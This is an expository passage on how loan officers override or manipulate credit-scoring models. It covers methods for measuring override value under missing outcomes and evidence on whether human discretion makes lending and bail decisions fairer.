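Loan officers can still influence a model's decisions when the bank bans overrides. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that made consumer loans entirely on hard information. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's details and ask for a new rating. They ran the scoring system 442,255 times for 242,011 applications. The officers' bonuses, which could reach a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on defaults.

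In May 2009, one officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from someone with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The system rejected it by a single rating step. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. He then changed the debts to €19,000, and it failed again. He put them back to €10,000 and made the loan. The bank's official records kept only the last version. The others were saved in a little-used risk-management system that most officers didn't know about.

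Officers sometimes have honest reasons to correct an application, so repeated scoring doesn't prove manipulation. But a change in the bank's cut-off helps to distinguish the two. Ratings ran from 1, the best, to 24. The bank accepted applicants rated 14 or better until the end of 2008, and only those rated 11 or better after that. An application first rated 12, for example, passed before the change but failed after it. Officers then scored such applications 0.83 more times on average, while they treated applications that still passed much as before. This suggests that they were not rescoring applications only to correct errors.

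Default rates show the same pattern. Under the old rule, 12.2% of borrowers who finished exactly at the cut-off after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those who reached it in one or two. Under the new rule, the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference at better ratings, where officers did not need to improve an application's rating to get it approved. Defaults were also higher when attempts came in quick succession and when officers had lowered the figures for the applicant's debts or costs. An officer could lower these figures by leaving something out, but needed documents to support a higher income.

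Some officers may have changed the figures because they knew something good about the borrower that the system had no place for, as the café's officer might have been tempted to do if his bank had banned overrides. But if such cases had been common, the extra loans should have performed better than they did. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the journal version of the study, estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor results did more of it towards the end of the year.

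This bank's official override rate was zero, but by changing inputs its officers were in effect approving people the model had declined. An open override puts a name and usually a reason on file, which a changed input does not. A changed input also damages the data for the next model, which will be trained on a borrower wrongly recorded as having €10,000 of debts. A low override rate is therefore reassuring only if the bank also checks the input changes that moved applications over the cut-off. Changing the bonus might do more good than such checks, because the same officers would probably have misused an open right to override.

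### Where the studies agree and conflict

The most consistent finding is that people make worse changes when they have a private reason to approve a loan. This has appeared in different countries and kinds of lending, whether officers override the model openly or change its inputs. A fair amount of evidence also supports overrides based on specific information. The Chinese officers did better when they could explain a strange item in a borrower's accounts, and Tian Lu told ASU News that the microloan evaluators in his experiment improved decisions by acting on identifiable signals. Requiring officers to write down their reasons may help, although they can learn to write convincing reasons for bad loans.

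Studies differ on whether a score changes behaviour when it is only advice. In Colombia, a score changed behaviour even before the committee saw it. Yanting Chen and co-authors, writing in the Journal of Banking and Finance, studied a lender that first gave its officers a score as advice and later let the algorithm decide unless an officer stepped in. Advice alone had no discernible effect on the officers' bias against borrowers from outside the area. The bias fell substantially once the algorithm's decisions became the default, and officers made only modest changes to those decisions. The findings may differ because the researchers measured different outcomes, and a committee can settle more cases without becoming less biased.

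Officers at the Zhejiang lender could also override the algorithm, and they changed its recommendations a great deal. They had to hold a meeting and write a decision for every file, whereas an officer who only has to act when he disagrees can save time by doing nothing. The way a lender organises the work may therefore affect how many overrides it gets, even if the model and everyone's authority stay the same.

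The studies also seem to conflict about difficult cases. In the US car-loan experiment, human underwriters fell further behind the machine as loans became more complex, and the Chinese officers did worst with borrowers who had several debts. Yet Costello and colleagues found that discretion helped most with private companies that outsiders knew little about, and Khoei found that human underwriting did better after the pandemic began. These results are easier to reconcile if cases can be difficult for different reasons. A borrower with six loans has a lot of figures to combine, which a model does well. With the café owner, or a borrower whose industry has just shut down, the most important fact isn't in the data. A lender will probably get better overrides if, instead of sending its officers every uncertain application, it sends them mainly those where a phone call or a visit could reveal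 something new.

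## How to measure overrides when some outcomes are never seen

In the 1,000-applicant example, the skilled officers earned the bank 38,000 more than the model would have earned alone. A real bank could not calculate this figure, because it would know whether the 50 people its officers approved against the model's advice repaid their loans, but not whether the 40 they rejected against it would have.

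### What an override is worth

When a bank compares its decision system with its model, only the disagreements matter. If the model and the officer both approve an applicant on the same terms, the bank makes the same loan either way. If both decline, it makes no loan. For approve-or-decline decisions, therefore:

*system value − model value = profit on low-side overrides − profit given up through high-side overrides*

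| | Officer approves | Officer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 660 loans, 27 default | 40 applicants, outcomes never seen |
| Model declines | 50 loans, 4 default | 250 applicants, outcomes never seen |

Of the 50 low-side overrides, 46 earned the bank 46,000 and four lost it 24,000, for a net gain of 22,000. The 40 applicants whom the officers declined would have earned the bank 40,000 if they had all repaid, or lost it 240,000 if they had all defaulted. Declining them therefore changed system value by between −40,000 and +240,000. Including the 22,000 gain from the low-side overrides, the bank knows only that its officers' overrides were worth between −18,000 and +262,000.

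Each of the 40 applicants who would have defaulted adds 7,000 to the value of the overrides, so the overrides are worth 7,000 × *d* − 18,000 in total, where *d* is the number who would have defaulted. If the officers had picked the 40 at random, about two would have defaulted, and the overrides would have lost the bank 4,000. With three defaulters, the bank would have gained 3,000, so whether the officers helped or hurt can depend on the unseen outcome of one applicant.

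The formula leaves out two complications. First, an officer may approve the same applicant as the model but change the amount or the rate. The bank sees how the applicant repaid on the officer's terms, but not how she would have repaid on the model's. This problem doesn't affect low-side overrides, because the model would have made no loan. Second, a bank may be short of money. If lending to the café owner means turning away another borrower, the bank should subtract the profit it would have made on the other borrower.

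### Why good officers make the data misleading

A bank can't observe whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, a gap in the data known as selective labels. This gap is a problem because officers decline people for reasons, and the better their reasons are, the less the declined applicants resemble the approved ones. If officers declined people at random, the two groups would be similar and the gap would do little harm.

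Suppose the bank in the example checks its model against its loan book. Of the 660 loans that both the model and the officers approved, 27 defaulted, or 4.1%. If the bank had made every loan the model approved, 5% would have defaulted. The model looks more accurate than it is because the officers rejected some of the bad loans it approved.

The distortion below the cut-off is more dangerous. Only four of the 50 low-side overrides defaulted, or 8%, and this bank breaks even at about 14%. Those 50 borrowers did well because officers had chosen them. If the bank approved all 300 applicants the model declines, 60 would default and the bank would lose 120,000. A manager who saw the 8% might conclude that the cut-off was too strict and approve them all, expecting a profit of 132,000. Collecting more loans of this kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

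The 250 applicants whom both the model and the officers declined don't affect the comparison between the current system and the current model. They matter if the bank considers a new model, which might approve some of them.

### Two drafts with opposite answers

Assumptions about missing outcomes can reverse a study's main result. This happened in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, which studies the Chinese lender whose officers had the final say over an AI model. The December 2025 and April 2026 drafts both analyse 18,490 loans and report the same profit from the officers' decisions. But the model would have earned slightly more than the officers according to the December draft, and less according to the April draft.

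| | December 2025 draft | April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rate assumed for loans the model rejected | The model's own suggested rate | Average rate on loans approved the month before |
| Average rate under the model, all loans | 18.15% | 16.39% |
| Average profit under the model (yuan) | 13,377 | 12,109 |
| Average profit under the officers (yuan) | 13,153 | 13,153 |
| Officers' mean effect (% of amount drawn) | −0.495 | +0.209 |
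| Officers' median effect (% of amount drawn) | +0.020 | +0.177 |

The main difference is the interest rate in the table's first row. The model had suggested terms even for the 61% of loans it wanted to reject. In December, Xia Chen and colleagues used these suggested rates to calculate what the model would have earned, but noted that many were very high and that it was unclear whether anyone would have borrowed at them. In April they used the average rate on the previous month's loans instead, reasoning that if the company had rejected these applicants, it would have lent the money to other people.

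Each draft also uses the other's method as a check, and most of the findings about soft information, personal ties and tiredness still hold. Those findings compare some loans with others, so they are less sensitive to a change that lowers the model's profit on most of the rejected loans. The officers' average effect, which was small to begin with, is very sensitive to that change. In December, large losses on a minority of loans had pulled the average below zero, although officers raised profit on 52% of loans.

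The April assumption is more realistic about what a rejection means, but it combines other borrowers' interest rate with the rejected borrower's record of repayment. If the company had lent the money to someone else, the calculation should use that person's risk of default as well as their interest rate. The company may instead have had money to spare. According to the December draft, the model had been rejecting so many applicants that it held back the company's growth, which suggests a shortage of approved borrowers. In that case, the model should get no credit for loans it would have refused, as in the formula above, and the officers' contribution would be much larger than either draft reports, provided those loans made money on average.

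Measuring an override also requires an assumption about how much the borrower would have drawn under the model's terms. In the December draft's worked example, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. The calculation assumes that with half the limit she would have drawn half as much, so the company would have earned 3,491 yuan under the model's decision, compared with 5,933 under the officer's. But the model's limit was high enough for her to draw the full 100,000. If she had, the company would have earned twice as much under the model's decision, or 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost it 1,049 yuan instead of gaining it 2,442.

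Both drafts also assume that different terms would not have changed anyone's risk of default. They scale each borrower's actual repayments to fit the amount the model recommended. The model's terms would have given the average borrower a smaller limit, which makes a debt easier to repay, but also a higher rate and eight fewer months to repay, which make it harder. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger. About 16% of the loans were in default, so even a modest change in risk could matter, although this company recovers most of what it lends.

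Some outcomes were missing only because the loans had not yet matured. Each draft drops about 24% of the company's 2024 loans for this reason. Officers usually gave borrowers longer to repay than the model recommended, so the dropped loans may include many of those where officers departed furthest from its recommendation.

### Lending to a few of the people officers refuse

A bank can avoid most of these assumptions by planning the measurement before it makes the decisions. The most direct method is to lend to a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse:

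1. The bank records the model's recommendation, including the terms, and then the officer's decision.
2. A lottery picks, say, one in ten of the high-side overrides, and the bank makes those loans on the model's terms.
3. When the loans have run their course, the bank multiplies the profit or loss on them by ten to estimate what all the high-side overrides gave up.

The bank can measure low-side overrides without a lottery, because it already knows what it earned on those loans and would have earned nothing by declining them. It therefore doesn't have to deny loans to applicants like the café owner for the sake of the experiment.

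In the example, the lottery would produce four trial loans for every 1,000 applications. If one in five of those borrowers defaults, the rate among the skilled officers' refusals, the average trial loan loses 400. If one in 20 defaults, the rate among the unskilled officers' refusals, it earns 650. So the experiment costs money only if the officers are right. After 25,000 applications, the bank would have 100 trial loans. About 20 would have defaulted if the officers were skilled and about five if they were choosing at random, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With skilled officers, the trial loans would lose about 40,000 in total, while the officers' overrides would have earned the bank about 950,000 over the same period. But 100 loans would be too few to distinguish a 5% default rate from a 7.5% one, which the bank might need to do if its officers were only slightly better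 than chance.

The method works only if the lottery is random and officers can't predict or influence it. An officer who knows that the bank may reverse his decision could become careless, or talk a doubtful applicant into withdrawing before the lottery. The applicants also have to accept the loans. If the safest applicants have already gone to another bank, the trial loans will make the officers' refusals look wiser than they were.

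There is also an ethical objection, because the bank would be lending to people whom an officer expects to default, and some of them would end up with debts they can't repay. The bank would have to exclude some applicants, such as those who had forged documents or to whom it couldn't lawfully lend. The estimate would then cover only the remaining refusals, which are probably less clear-cut.

The bank can use a similar lottery to measure changes to the terms. When the model and the officer would both approve a loan but propose different rates or amounts, the bank can choose between them at random. This is less troubling, since the applicant gets a loan either way. It would also have answered the question that the two Chinese drafts could only address with a guess, at least for loans that the model approved.

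### Hiding the recommendation in some cases

Some banks will not lend against an officer's judgement, even as a test. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that leaves every final decision to a person. For each case, a random draw determines whether the person sees the algorithm's recommendation.

Suppose the bank tries this with two groups of 1,000 applicants. Its officers do as well as the skilled officers in the earlier example when they see the recommendation, and somewhat worse when they don't.

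| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 710 | 680 |
| Loans repaid | 679 | 642 |
| Loans that default | 31 | 38 |
| Profit | 493,000 | 414,000 |
| Defaults among loans the model would approve | 27 of 660 | 32 of 640 |

The recommendation raised profit by 79,000. The bank can also estimate the effect on wrongful declines, although it can't see which declines were wrong. If *R* people in a group would repay and the officers approve *A* of them, they wrongly decline *R* − *A*. The bank doesn't know *R*, but it formed the groups at random, so *R* should be about the same in both and roughly cancel out when the bank subtracts one group's wrongful declines from the other's. Officers who saw the recommendation lent to 37 more people who repaid, so they wrongly declined about 37 fewer.

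Ben-Michael and colleagues then let the decision-maker choose how much each kind of mistake matters. In lending, the loss would be the number of bad approvals plus a weight times the number of wrongful declines. A weight of one-sixth reproduces this bank's profit, because a default costs it six times as much as a missed good loan. Someone more concerned about applicants could choose a higher weight. People who disagree about the weight can still use the same experiment, because its data show for which weights the recommendation is an improvement.

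Besides random assignment, the method requires that the recommendation affect repayment only through the officer's decision to approve or decline. This fails if seeing the recommendation leads the officer to charge a different interest rate, since the rate can itself cause a default. The method also requires that one case not influence the next. In Colombia, earlier cases apparently did influence later ones once committees had learned to work out the score for themselves.

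This experiment shows whether the model helps the officers. To find out whether the officers improve on the model, the bank needs a group of applications that the model decides alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues say researchers can add such a group. Without it, the bank can still calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. The range from −18,000 to +262,000 is one example, and the hidden group can narrow it.

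The model would approve about 700 people in each group, and each 700 should include about the same number of potential defaulters. In the hidden group, 32 of them got loans and defaulted, so there must be at least 32 potential defaulters among the 700. In the other group, only 27 got loans and defaulted, so at least five of the 40 people whom those officers declined must have been potential defaulters. The overrides were therefore worth at least 5 × 7,000 − 18,000, or 17,000. This shows that the officers improved on the model, without the bank lending to any of the 40, but with groups this small a difference of five defaults could easily be luck, so a real bank would need many more applications.

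Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. An algorithm uses the person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommends one of the two options. Courts also have a selective-labels problem, because if a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it.

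In the 1,891 cases analysed, judges agreed with the algorithm about 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation and 75.5% of the time when they saw it. Seeing it did not significantly reduce their mistakes. The bounds showed that always following the algorithm would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions did. The results come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

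Recommendations can also change decisions without making them more accurate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30% to 40% more likely. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. If loan officers react the same way, a bank that moves its cut-off also changes how its officers decide, and what it learned about overrides under the old cut-off may no longer apply.

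### Comparing lenient and strict officers

A bank that assigns applications to officers at random, as the Chinese lender did, may already have the data for another method. Suppose two officers each receive 700 applicants whom the model would approve. The lenient officer declines 20, and 31 of his loans default. The strict officer declines 60, and 23 of his loans default. Random assignment makes their applicants similar, so the strict officer's 40 additional refusals prevented eight defaults, or one for every five refusals. Those 40 refusals made the bank 16,000.

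With more officers, the bank can plot each officer's defaults against their refusals and extend the line to an imaginary officer who refuses nobody. In this example, the line predicts 35 defaults among 700 loans. The bank can therefore estimate how many defaults the model would produce alone without making any loans that its officers opposed.

The extended line is the weakest part of the method, because even the lenient officer refused 20 people. If he refused only the most alarming applicants, half of them might have defaulted, and the model alone would have produced 41 defaults instead of 35. The comparison also assumes that the strict officer refuses everyone the lenient one would, and others too. If one officer distrusts restaurants and the other distrusts taxi firms, the difference in their defaults doesn't describe any single group of applicants. And if the strict officer also charges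 higher rates or checks on borrowers more often, the bank can't attribute the difference to his refusals.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) develops methods for measuring how human discretion changes the accuracy of an algorithm's decisions when some outcomes are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues list it among studies that compare decision-makers of differing strictness. Its decision-makers were bail judges in a US city, and its data begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

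90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. Liu's loan officers also tended to overreact to such events.

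The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge who does worse than the algorithm overall can still be right in many cases. A manager may find it more useful to know how much the judges differed. A bank with similar officers would lose money on overrides as a whole, and might ban overrides even though one officer in ten was improving on the model. It could do better by letting only those officers override, if it could identify them. This is difficult because some unskilled officers will have good results in any one year by chance. The bank should choose its best officers on one set of loans and check their results on another.

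The two bail studies could both be right, even though the algorithm did worse than the judges in Dane County and better than most judges in the other study. They cover different places and algorithms and use different methods. The Dane County algorithm was also harsher than the judges, and when they disagreed, it was usually the one recommending cash bail. An algorithm can rank people well and still make many mistakes if its cut-off is too strict. A bank that found its officers beating its model should check for this, because moving the cut-off might bring much of the same benefit.

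### From bail to credit

In court and at a bank, someone receives a recommendation and may override it, and one of the two possible decisions leaves the outcome unseen. The same methods therefore apply to lending, but the 90% figure doesn't. A loan officer who can visit an applicant's café may learn more than a judge does at a bail hearing. But he may also earn a bonus for lending, which gives him a reason to override that the judge doesn't have.

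Loans are also harder to study than bail in some ways. Both bail studies treat the decision as a choice between two options, but a strict loan officer may act on his doubts by lending less or charging more, which the bank would record as an approval. A bank running an experiment could deal with this by having officers decide yes or no first and then setting the terms by a fixed rule. It would then need a separate test to measure what officers normally add by adjusting terms. The bank would also have to wait longer for results, possibly five years for a loan like the one the café owner first requested, and by then it may have replaced both the model and the officer. It could get results sooner by looking at late payments in the first year, but it might miss defaults that come later.

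### Estimating repayment without an experiment

Credit analysts have long used methods called *reject inference* to fill in the missing outcomes. In a simple version, the analyst assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as the bank's borrowers with similar scores. This costs the bank nothing and puts no borrower at risk.

It works badly for judging overrides, because it assumes that officers know nothing useful beyond the recorded data. In the example, 4.1% of the loans that both the model and the officers approved ended in default. Applying that rate to the 40 refusals gives 1.6 defaulters, and the value of all the overrides then comes out at about −6,500. The analyst would report that the officers had lost the bank money, when they had made it 38,000. By refusing the right people, the officers lowered the default rate that the analyst used to estimate how those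 people would have done.

Some analysts multiply the default rate because refused applicants are probably riskier than they look. The result then depends on the multiplier. If the analyst multiplies the 4.1% by 1.5, the officers still lose the bank about 800, but if he doubles it, they make the bank about 4,900. Unless the multiplier comes from trial loans or other evidence, it is a guess about how good the officers are, which is what the analyst is trying to measure.

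Credit bureau records can supply some of the missing outcomes. An applicant whom one bank refuses may borrow from another, and the bureau's records will usually show whether she repaid. But her new loan may be smaller or more expensive than the one the first bank refused. People whom every lender refused don't appear in these records as borrowers, and they are probably riskier than those who found a loan elsewhere.

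When a bank has no such evidence, it can report a range that depends on stated assumptions. Suppose the bank assumes that its officers are no worse than chance at choosing whom to refuse, and that no more than half of the 40 would have defaulted. Then between 2 and 20 of them would have defaulted, and the overrides were worth between −4,000 and +122,000. A manager can see which assumption produces each end of the range and decide whether to believe it.

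### Testing whether officers know something extra

A bank may first want to know whether its officers have any useful information that the model lacks. Alur and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The test pairs cases that are the same, or nearly the same, in the recorded data. If an officer knows nothing beyond those data, swapping his two predictions within a pair should make them no less accurate on average.

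To use this test, a bank could have officers record how risky they think each borrower is before they see the outcome. It would then look for pairs of approved borrowers with almost identical files, where one defaulted and the other repaid. Suppose it finds 40 such pairs, and the officer had rated the defaulter as riskier in 28 of them. An officer who was guessing would get about 20 right, and would get 28 or more only about 1% of the time, so this officer probably knew something that wasn't in the file.

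The bank should use ratings made before the officer sets the terms, or compare only loans with the same terms. Otherwise, a borrower might default because the officer thought she was risky and charged her more. The test also covers only people who received loans, so it can miss knowledge that officers use mainly to refuse applicants. If the bank uses a lottery to give loans to some of the applicants it would have refused, it can include those loans too.

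An officer can pass this test and still lose the bank money. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors appeared to use information that a standard screening tool lacked, even though the tool was arguably more accurate than they were. A loan officer may similarly learn something true and relevant about a borrower but give it too much weight. The bank might then do better to have the officer record what he learned and let the model use it to make the final decision.

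## Whether human overrides make lending fairer

A bank can calculate what its overrides earn in total without learning which applicants they help. Some people hope that loan officers will correct a model's unfair mistakes. If misfortunes like the café owner's road closure are more common in one group, a model that uses only the missed payments will wrongly decline more of that group's members. HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. Lu and Zhang found that gender gaps narrowed when people rethought a model's advice. Others worry that a lender will remove race and sex from its model and then give the final say to an officer who can see or guess both.

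### A fair model with unfair decisions

US law recognises two forms of discrimination in lending. *Disparate treatment* means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a disadvantage, without a business need that justifies it. An officer who is stricter with Black applicants commits disparate treatment, while a model can cause disparate impact even if it uses no data on race.

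Suppose two banks each have 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. As in the earlier example, each bank's model approves 700 of them, and its officers make 50 low-side and 40 high-side overrides.

| | Harbour Bank, group A | Harbour Bank, group B | Hill Bank, group A | Hill Bank, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 350 | 350 | 380 | 320 |
| Low-side overrides | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
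| High-side overrides | 10 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Final approvals | 380 | 330 | 355 | 355 |
| Final approval rate | 76% | 66% | 71% | 71% |

A common fairness test is the *adverse impact ratio*, one group's approval rate divided by another's. Harbour Bank's model approves both groups equally often, so its ratio is 1, but the ratio for the bank's final decisions is 0.87. Hill Bank's model has a ratio of 0.84, but the ratio for the bank's final decisions is 1. Testing only the models would pass Harbour and fail Hill, even though only Hill ends up approving both groups equally often. Counting overrides wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both banks have the same number.

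Approval rates alone don't show whether a bank is fair. Hill Bank's officers may have closed the gap in approval rates by refusing 35 people in group A who would have repaid. Unequal rates don't prove prejudice either. Suppose that in each group, one in five of the people Harbour Bank's officers refused would have defaulted. Their refusals were then equally accurate for both groups, yet they wrongly declined 24 people in group B and only 8 in group A. The officers may have disliked group B, or more of its members may have had income that the bank couldn't verify. To find out which, the bank needs to compare applicants from the two groups who are alike in everything else that matters to the decision.

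### Mortgage lenders and race-blind software

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) makes this comparison for nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through automated underwriting software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. The software may not use race or a stand-in for it, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, and lenders can depart from its recommendation. Since 2018, all but small lenders have had to report the recommendation to regulators along with their own decision, the applicant's race and the main facts about the loan.

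The bottom three rows of the table show how much more often lenders denied minority applicants than White applicants with the same recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans. The comparison also adjusts for differences between lenders, counties and months.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software does not recommend approval | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
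| Lender denies the loan | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Extra denials, all applications (percentage points) | – | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Extra denials where the software recommends approval | – | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Extra denials where it does not | – | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Most of the gap between Black and White applicants was already present in the software's recommendations. If lenders had always followed them, the gap would still have been about 9 points. Both kinds of override widened it. Lenders more often rejected Black applicants than similar White applicants when the software recommended approval (high-side overrides), and less often approved them when it recommended rejection (low-side overrides).

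The remaining 2-point gap is much smaller than the 8 points that Alicia Munnell and colleagues found in a well-known study of mortgage lending in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues think even 2 points overstates the role of discrimination. The software recommended approval for Black applicants 1.5 points less often than for White applicants with the same recorded data. Since the software can't use race, it must have used information the researchers couldn't see, such as savings. Lenders may have applied tougher standards to the same information.

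To test this, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with its White applicants. The strictest third denied Black applicants 3.8 percentage points more often than similar White applicants, while the gap was 0.7 points at the most lenient third. Strict lenders' borrowers also fell behind on payments less often than expected from their recorded risk, so the extra strictness probably screened out some real risk.

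This evidence doesn't rule out prejudice. A lender that refuses more people has more chances to refuse them unfairly, which could also produce a larger gap at strict lenders. Splitting the repayment data by race would help to settle the question, but that isn't possible. Hidden risk also explains little of the gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants, whom the software treated almost exactly like similar White applicants. Lenders often attributed these extra denials to incomplete applications or to information they couldn't verify. The applicants may have had real difficulty with the paperwork, or the lender's staff may have helped them less.

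A survey of people who got mortgages suggests that they received unequal help. Overall, 21% had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely to have had to do so than similar White borrowers. The service applicants get can decide whether their applications succeed, but it is never recorded as an override. The study also left out applications that borrowers withdrew or didn't complete, so it would not show whether officers gave up sooner on some applicants than on others.

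Not every departure from the software is a personal judgement. Many lenders have fixed rules that are stricter than the software's, and some refuse a loan because the house is worth less than expected. The gap between Black and White applicants was about 2 points larger at online lenders, whose staff have less personal contact with borrowers, than at other lenders. This is hard to explain if the gap comes mainly from officers reacting to applicants in person. In the journal version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) still conclude that hidden risk explains at least part of the gap of 1 to 2 points.

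### Mispriced loans with no officer involved

Unfairness can also start in the model. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US online platform where software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The model does not use race or gender. For the audit, the platform estimated both for the borrowers of 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, mainly from their names.

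The audit relies on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices every loan according to its risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return, and a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men earned 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. By this test, the platform overcharged women relative to men and gave Black borrowers relatively good terms.

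Comparing default rates would have been simpler but could mislead. Suppose a lender correctly accepts everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most of the accepted applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the groups' default rates will differ widely even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Returns mostly avoid this problem because riskier borrowers pay higher rates. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned slightly more than average, but they earned less than average.

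Coots and colleagues trace the differences partly to poor calibration. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The platform would not share its risk scores, so the researchers inferred this from a model they built with the same variables, which may behave differently. Returns are known only for loans the platform made, so the researchers can't tell whether it wrongly declined more people in some groups.

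An officer who could override the model would have had little chance of correcting these errors. The overestimate for women appears only in the average over thousands of loans, and the score in any one woman's file would look plausible. Even if the officer knew about the error, correcting it would mean treating applicants differently by sex, which is illegal. The same law stops the platform from adding race and gender to the model, although the researchers found that doing so could fix the calibration. The fix would also raise prices for Black borrowers, which many people would not consider fairer.

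### Professionals with a biased adviser

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In 2023, they recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

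Before that, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants. For the lending test, each received 100 units of experimental money (about €4.30), which grew to 300. They could give back any amount, and returned 108 on average. For the hiring test, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score.

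Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Some decided alone, some had advice from a fair model, and some had advice from a generic one. Those with advice could see how the model had rated each characteristic. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent its discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people overrode the fair model's advice to suit these preferences. The experiment therefore supports the worry that discretion brings prejudice back, and gives little reason to expect that people will correct a biased model.

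Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary that people followed the model's advice in 55% of cases. Someone choosing between two applicants by tossing a coin would agree with the model about half the time, so people were far from following it blindly. The professionals often overrode the advice, but apparently not in the cases where it was unfair.

The professionals in the experiment knew nothing about the applicants that the generic model didn't know, and they couldn't visit a business or ask a question. Lu and Zhang's evaluators also failed to improve on their model when they had explanations but few facts. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did. In the researchers' own checks, the generic lending model was right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair one, so following the biased advice could be profitable. Every "borrower" had the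 money to repay, so the lending test measured honesty or generosity more than credit risk.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. Participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Officers with more information and clear instructions could still get better results, but a lender would have to test this.

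### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that leaving uncertain cases to staff can discriminate even if no one involved is prejudiced. They analyse a hypothetical UK lender that uses *selective abstention*. When the model is too uncertain about an applicant, the system withholds its prediction and a person decides without it.

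Groups that lenders have served badly in the past tend to have thinner or less complete credit records, so a model's predictions about them are often less certain. If the predictions are too uncertain to use for 10% of group A and 30% of group B, a lender with 500 applicants from each will send 50 people from A and 150 from B to a loan officer. Those people will wait longer, and their result will depend more on which officer they get. Two people who are equally likely to repay may therefore go through different processes because the model had less data on one person's group. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference in procedure can itself count as a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010, though a lender may be able to defend it as a proportionate way to meet a legitimate aim.

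They measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If *p* is the predicted probability of default, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the model is sure of the outcome and reaches a maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. This suits a model that predicts the more likely outcome, but not a lender with a much lower cut-off. The café owner's bank breaks even at 10%, so it should clearly decline an applicant with a 50% risk, despite the maximum entropy. The café owner, at 12%, is a borderline case but has an entropy of only 0.53. It would make more sense for a real lender to refer people whose risk is close to its cut-off. This could also send more of one group to an officer, but it would be the group with more applicants near the cut-off, which may not be the one with the thinnest records.

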